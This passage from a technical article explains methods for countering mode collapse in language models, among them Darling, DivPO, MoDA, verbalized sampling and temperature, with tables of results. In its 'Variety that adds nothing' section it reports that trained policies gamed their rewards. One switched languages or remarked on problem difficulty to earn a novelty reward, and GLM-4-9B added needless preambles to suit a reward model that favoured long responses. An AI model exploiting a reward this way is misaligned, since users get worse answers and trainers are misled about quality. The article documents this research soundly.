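Here n is the number of responses, and d is 1 if two responses differ in meaning and 0 if they are equivalent. A classifier trained on human-labelled pairs assigns d. For maths, the researchers trained a separate classifier on labels from Llama 3.3 70B. GRPO then uses r′ in place of r and does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

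The table is a worked example with an invented group of four coffee jokes, two of which are the same joke in different words. Here, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.

| Joke | Quality | D | Combined reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | 0.90 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Police report, reworded | 0.85 | 2/3 | 0.57 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
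| Latte in therapy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| A weak pun | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Rewarding quality alone would push the policy towards the police-report joke. The combined reward moves the therapy joke from third place to first and stops reinforcing the repeated joke, while the weak pun stays last.

With a pass-or-fail checker, the combined reward can reverse the sampling loop that narrows GRPO policies. Suppose eight responses contain five copies of correct solution A, one copy of correct solution B and two different wrong answers. Ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 give each correct response an advantage of +0.25, so A's total advantage is 1.25 and B's is 0.25. Under the combined reward, each copy of A gets 3/7, B gets 1, and wrong answers still get 0 however unusual they are. A's total advantage falls to 0.18 and B's rises to 0.61.

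Reward model scores are harder to combine with D because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every quality score in the table would leave the quality ranking unchanged but put the weak pun above both police-report jokes in the combined ranking. If scores are negative, multiplying by a smaller D brings them closer to zero, so a repeated response scores higher than a distinct one of the same quality. Developers therefore have to set the scale of the scores before using this formula.

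Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts. They measured quality by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and variety by the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench. Darling also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO without that step.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
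| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Combined reward with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Combined reward without the division (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation accounts for more than half of Darling's quality gain over standard GRPO, but does little for variety on its own. The combined reward restores variety, far more effectively without the division, which the researchers say magnifies tiny, noisy differences between scores. On difficult general prompts, Darling won slightly less often than GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%), although the error ranges overlap.

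Llama 3.3 70B had a win rate of 80.4% when trained with Darling, compared with 73.3% with GRPO. Its number of distinct responses was 2.95 before training, 2.31 with GRPO and 4.26 with Darling. On four maths competitions, Darling raised Qwen3-4B's average Pass@1 from 23.4% to 26.9% and its Pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%.

### Training numbered roles to differ

DivPO and Darling change what a model does with every prompt, including those that need only one answer. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, makes variety optional. It trains one model to answer differently depending on a number in its system prompt:

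1. Before training, sample five responses to each prompt from the starting model and record their lowest, average and highest reward model scores.
2. During training, generate six responses to each prompt, telling the model each time that it is role 1, role 2 and so on.
3. Set a quality threshold for the prompt from the recorded scores.
4. Give every response a quality reward. Responses that reach the threshold also earn a diversity reward, equal to half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five.
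5. Subtract penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting, then update the model with GRPO.

The threshold is s_min + α(s_max − s_mean), where α sets how strict it is. If the starting model's responses scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 3, so a below-average response could still earn the diversity reward. Measuring diversity against the nearest response instead of the average prevents one outlier from raising everyone's reward. In the group of four jokes, both versions of the police-report joke would earn almost nothing for diversity.

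To get varied answers after training, a user runs the prompt once under each role. Without a role, the model gives its ordinary answer. In 100 responses to a request to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B gave 18.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on 10,000 prompts, a fifth of them from Infinity-Chat. They also trained Qwen3-8B with DivPO and Darling, providing an outside test of both methods. The table gives results with Qwen's reasoning mode off. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers to new Infinity-Chat prompts, and accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks.

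| Training of Qwen3-8B | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| Darling, with its original prompt source | 0.185 | 62.7% |
| Darling, with MoDA's training prompts | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

DivPO produced more variety than Darling here, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different models and measures, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. The role prompts explain only part of MoDA's result. The untrained model in the table answered without these prompts, but MoDA's embedding diversity was still 77% higher than the untrained model's when both used them.

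The accuracy column comes from benchmarks such as school maths, which the model answered without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gives 25%, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

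Direct quality scores for the varied answers are less consistent. With reasoning off, Qwen's score on NoveltyBench rose from 4.58 to 5.47, but its score for generating scientific hypotheses fell from 4.03 to 3.80. With reasoning on, its NoveltyBench score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a task that involves generating future research contributions, MoDA barely increased variety and slightly lowered quality.

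### Fine-tuning toward a target distribution

When developers know the right distribution of answers, they can train on it directly without a grader. They collect answers from many members of the target population, fine-tune the model to predict individual answers, and stop when its predictions on held-out answers no longer improve.

The fine-tuning objective encourages a model to match how often people give each answer, because it heavily penalises low probabilities on answers that people do give. Suppose people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an average loss of 1.55, while one that matches the true shares has a loss of 1.03, the lowest possible.

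*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* applied this to opinion surveys and programming problems by training a small set of added weights in each of four models. Training on about 3,000 survey responses brought all four models close to the human level of repetition, and the improvement held when the comparison included only respondents whose answers were not used in training. All four models also moved closer to the human level on programming problems.

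The study didn't measure how quality changed. Survey opinions have no correct answer, and nobody checked that the programs worked, so the fine-tuned models could have matched human variety while making more mistakes. The method also requires a large sample of answers from the right population, which is realistic for surveys but much harder to get for something like advice on a user's particular problem.

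### Variety that adds nothing

A policy can earn a diversity reward by varying its responses in unhelpful ways. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other response contained, the policy learned to write in another language or comment on how hard the problem was. Its average Pass@1 on maths fell below that of ordinary GRPO.

Measuring meaning instead of wording makes this harder, but the classifier may count answers as different when a user would not. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. The Darling model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, each with several sentences of justification despite the instruction. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct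 because their reasons differ, but a user who had asked for only a name would see a repeat.

Irrelevant answers can also produce a large embedding distance. With reasoning on, MoDA's average distance on Infinity-Chat prompts reached 0.909, which implies a similarity of about 0.09. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, answers to unrelated queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. The comparison is rough because the encoders may differ, but answers to the same question should be more similar than answers to unrelated ones. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives no quality scores for these MoDA answers.

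Another of its examples is a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are all real books, and some are well known, but the model seems to have varied the end of a title more than it drew on the range of books in such lists.

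Quality thresholds help, and removing MoDA's quality reward made its varied answers far less accurate. But thresholds can't correct the grader's mistakes. MoDA's reward model tended to favour long responses, and GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless preambles. Deleting these preambles raised GLM-4-9B's NoveltyBench score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

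DivPO carries a different risk because it selects the most unusual response that scored well. If 40 of 100 responses are in the good group and one of them is nonsense, the nonsense may well be the least probable of the 40 and become the preferred response. Darling's multiplication has the most influence when a policy has nearly collapsed. If seven of eight responses tell the same joke, each has a D of 1/7, so the eighth earns more than they do even if its quality is only just over a seventh of theirs. This helps bad alternatives recover as well as good ones.

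### Why a higher temperature helps little

Temperature changes how evenly a model samples from its existing distribution. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the most likely token less probable, and the original distribution determines which other tokens gain probability.

Suppose a collapsed model gives its default next token a probability of 99%. Ten good alternatives share 0.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

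| Temperature | Default | Good alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 22% | 7% | 71% |

No temperature gives the good alternatives more than about 8% of the probability. Each unsuitable token is extremely improbable, but there are so many that together they receive most of the probability the default loses. At a temperature of 1.5, a response with twenty positions like this one would have only a 3% chance of avoiding every unsuitable token.

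Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that token probabilities in real models have a sharp peak, followed by a tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. Larger models were only slightly more reliable at ranking valid tokens above invalid ones.

Adjusting the sampling temperature still works when a distribution is only moderately uneven. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that it didn't fix the lack of variety in the people Llama invented, because quality fell sharply. Li and colleagues found that Darling gave a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2.

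### Verbalized sampling

Prompting can produce answers other than the default without changing the model or its sampling settings. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses, usually five, each with a numerical probability. The prompt can also ask for responses sampled from the full distribution, or only for unlikely ones, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. The user then picks one or keeps the whole set. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses through six such requests because quality declined when they asked for too many at once.

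They compared this with asking for one response at a time and with asking for five responses without probabilities. The embedding score is the average distance between responses, expressed as a percentage and averaged across models. In a separate study, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One response | Five responses | Five with probabilities |
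|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, accounted for 59% of the improvement in stories, 66% in poems and 89% in jokes. In human ratings, however, the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, where the plain list made little difference.

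The standard version lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Variants that asked the model to reason first, or to continue the list over several turns, avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, 100 direct responses covered 10% of the correct answers on average. The plain list covered 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. With both methods, the share of responses that were correct fell from 100% to 96%.

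Verbalized sampling also worked on Tülu 3 70B, a model whose training stages are public. With direct requests for poems, the model's diversity score fell from 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30, compared with 45.4 for the base model. A different prompt could still bring out many of the alternatives, so preference training had not erased them.

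Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. The most typical coffee joke is one particular joke, but the most typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. They also argue that asking for each response's probability makes the typical response resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining. The variety can't come only from the model seeing the earlier items in a list and avoiding repeats. Asking for another response in each new turn also shows the model its earlier answers, yet it produced less variety than the plain list on poems (14.9) and stories (26.0).

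All these results come from the researchers' own tests of models released in 2024 and 2025. Other prompting methods have transferred poorly. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested String Seed of Thought, which has a model generate a random string and use it as a source of randomness. With Qwen3-8B, the method raised embedding diversity on Infinity-Chat from 0.136 to 0.178, but on NoveltyBench diversity fell slightly and the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 0.46.

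### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

The model generates these probabilities as text, and they aren't measurements of its actual chance of giving each response. In the coffee example, the verbalized list left out the police-report joke that the model gives by default, and the five jokes it included had stated probabilities of 0.06 to 0.15.

The probabilities a model states may partly reflect how common an answer is. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged the numbers over ten trials, the averages were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12. A model could do this by knowing which states people mention most, and the same check is impossible for jokes that nobody has counted. Across 40 questions of this kind, the answers that verbalized sampling produced were much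 further from the dataset's proportions, with an average divergence of 3.50.

In their simulated charity conversations, the researchers had to choose one candidate at each turn. Choosing according to the stated probabilities worked well when they fixed the number of candidates at five, but choosing at random worked well when the model decided how many to offer. The stated probabilities are therefore best treated as part of a prompt that encourages variety. Anyone who wants to use them as real probabilities, for example to simulate a survey, would need to check them against data from people.

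### What each method requires

| Method | Retraining | Access to the model | Judge of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Yes | Weights, or a service that trains on preference pairs | Model probability, word frequency or an AI judge |
| Darling | Yes | Weights | Trained classifier |
| MoDA | Yes | Weights | Embedding distance |
| Fine-tuning toward a target | Yes | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | None for training |
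| Higher temperature | No | Sampling settings | None |
| Verbalized sampling | No | Prompt only | None |

DivPO, Darling and MoDA also need a reward model or checker to tell good responses from bad ones. Fine-tuning needs a large sample of human answers instead. The prompting and sampling methods can also be used with a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues found that combining verbalized sampling with different temperatures further improved the balance between quality and variety.

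The methods also differ in who benefits. Verbalized sampling and MoDA's roles help users who know to ask for alternatives. If a million people each send the same plain request for a coffee joke, they will still get the default unless the developer retrains the model to vary its answers or automatically adds a varied role or prompt to each request.
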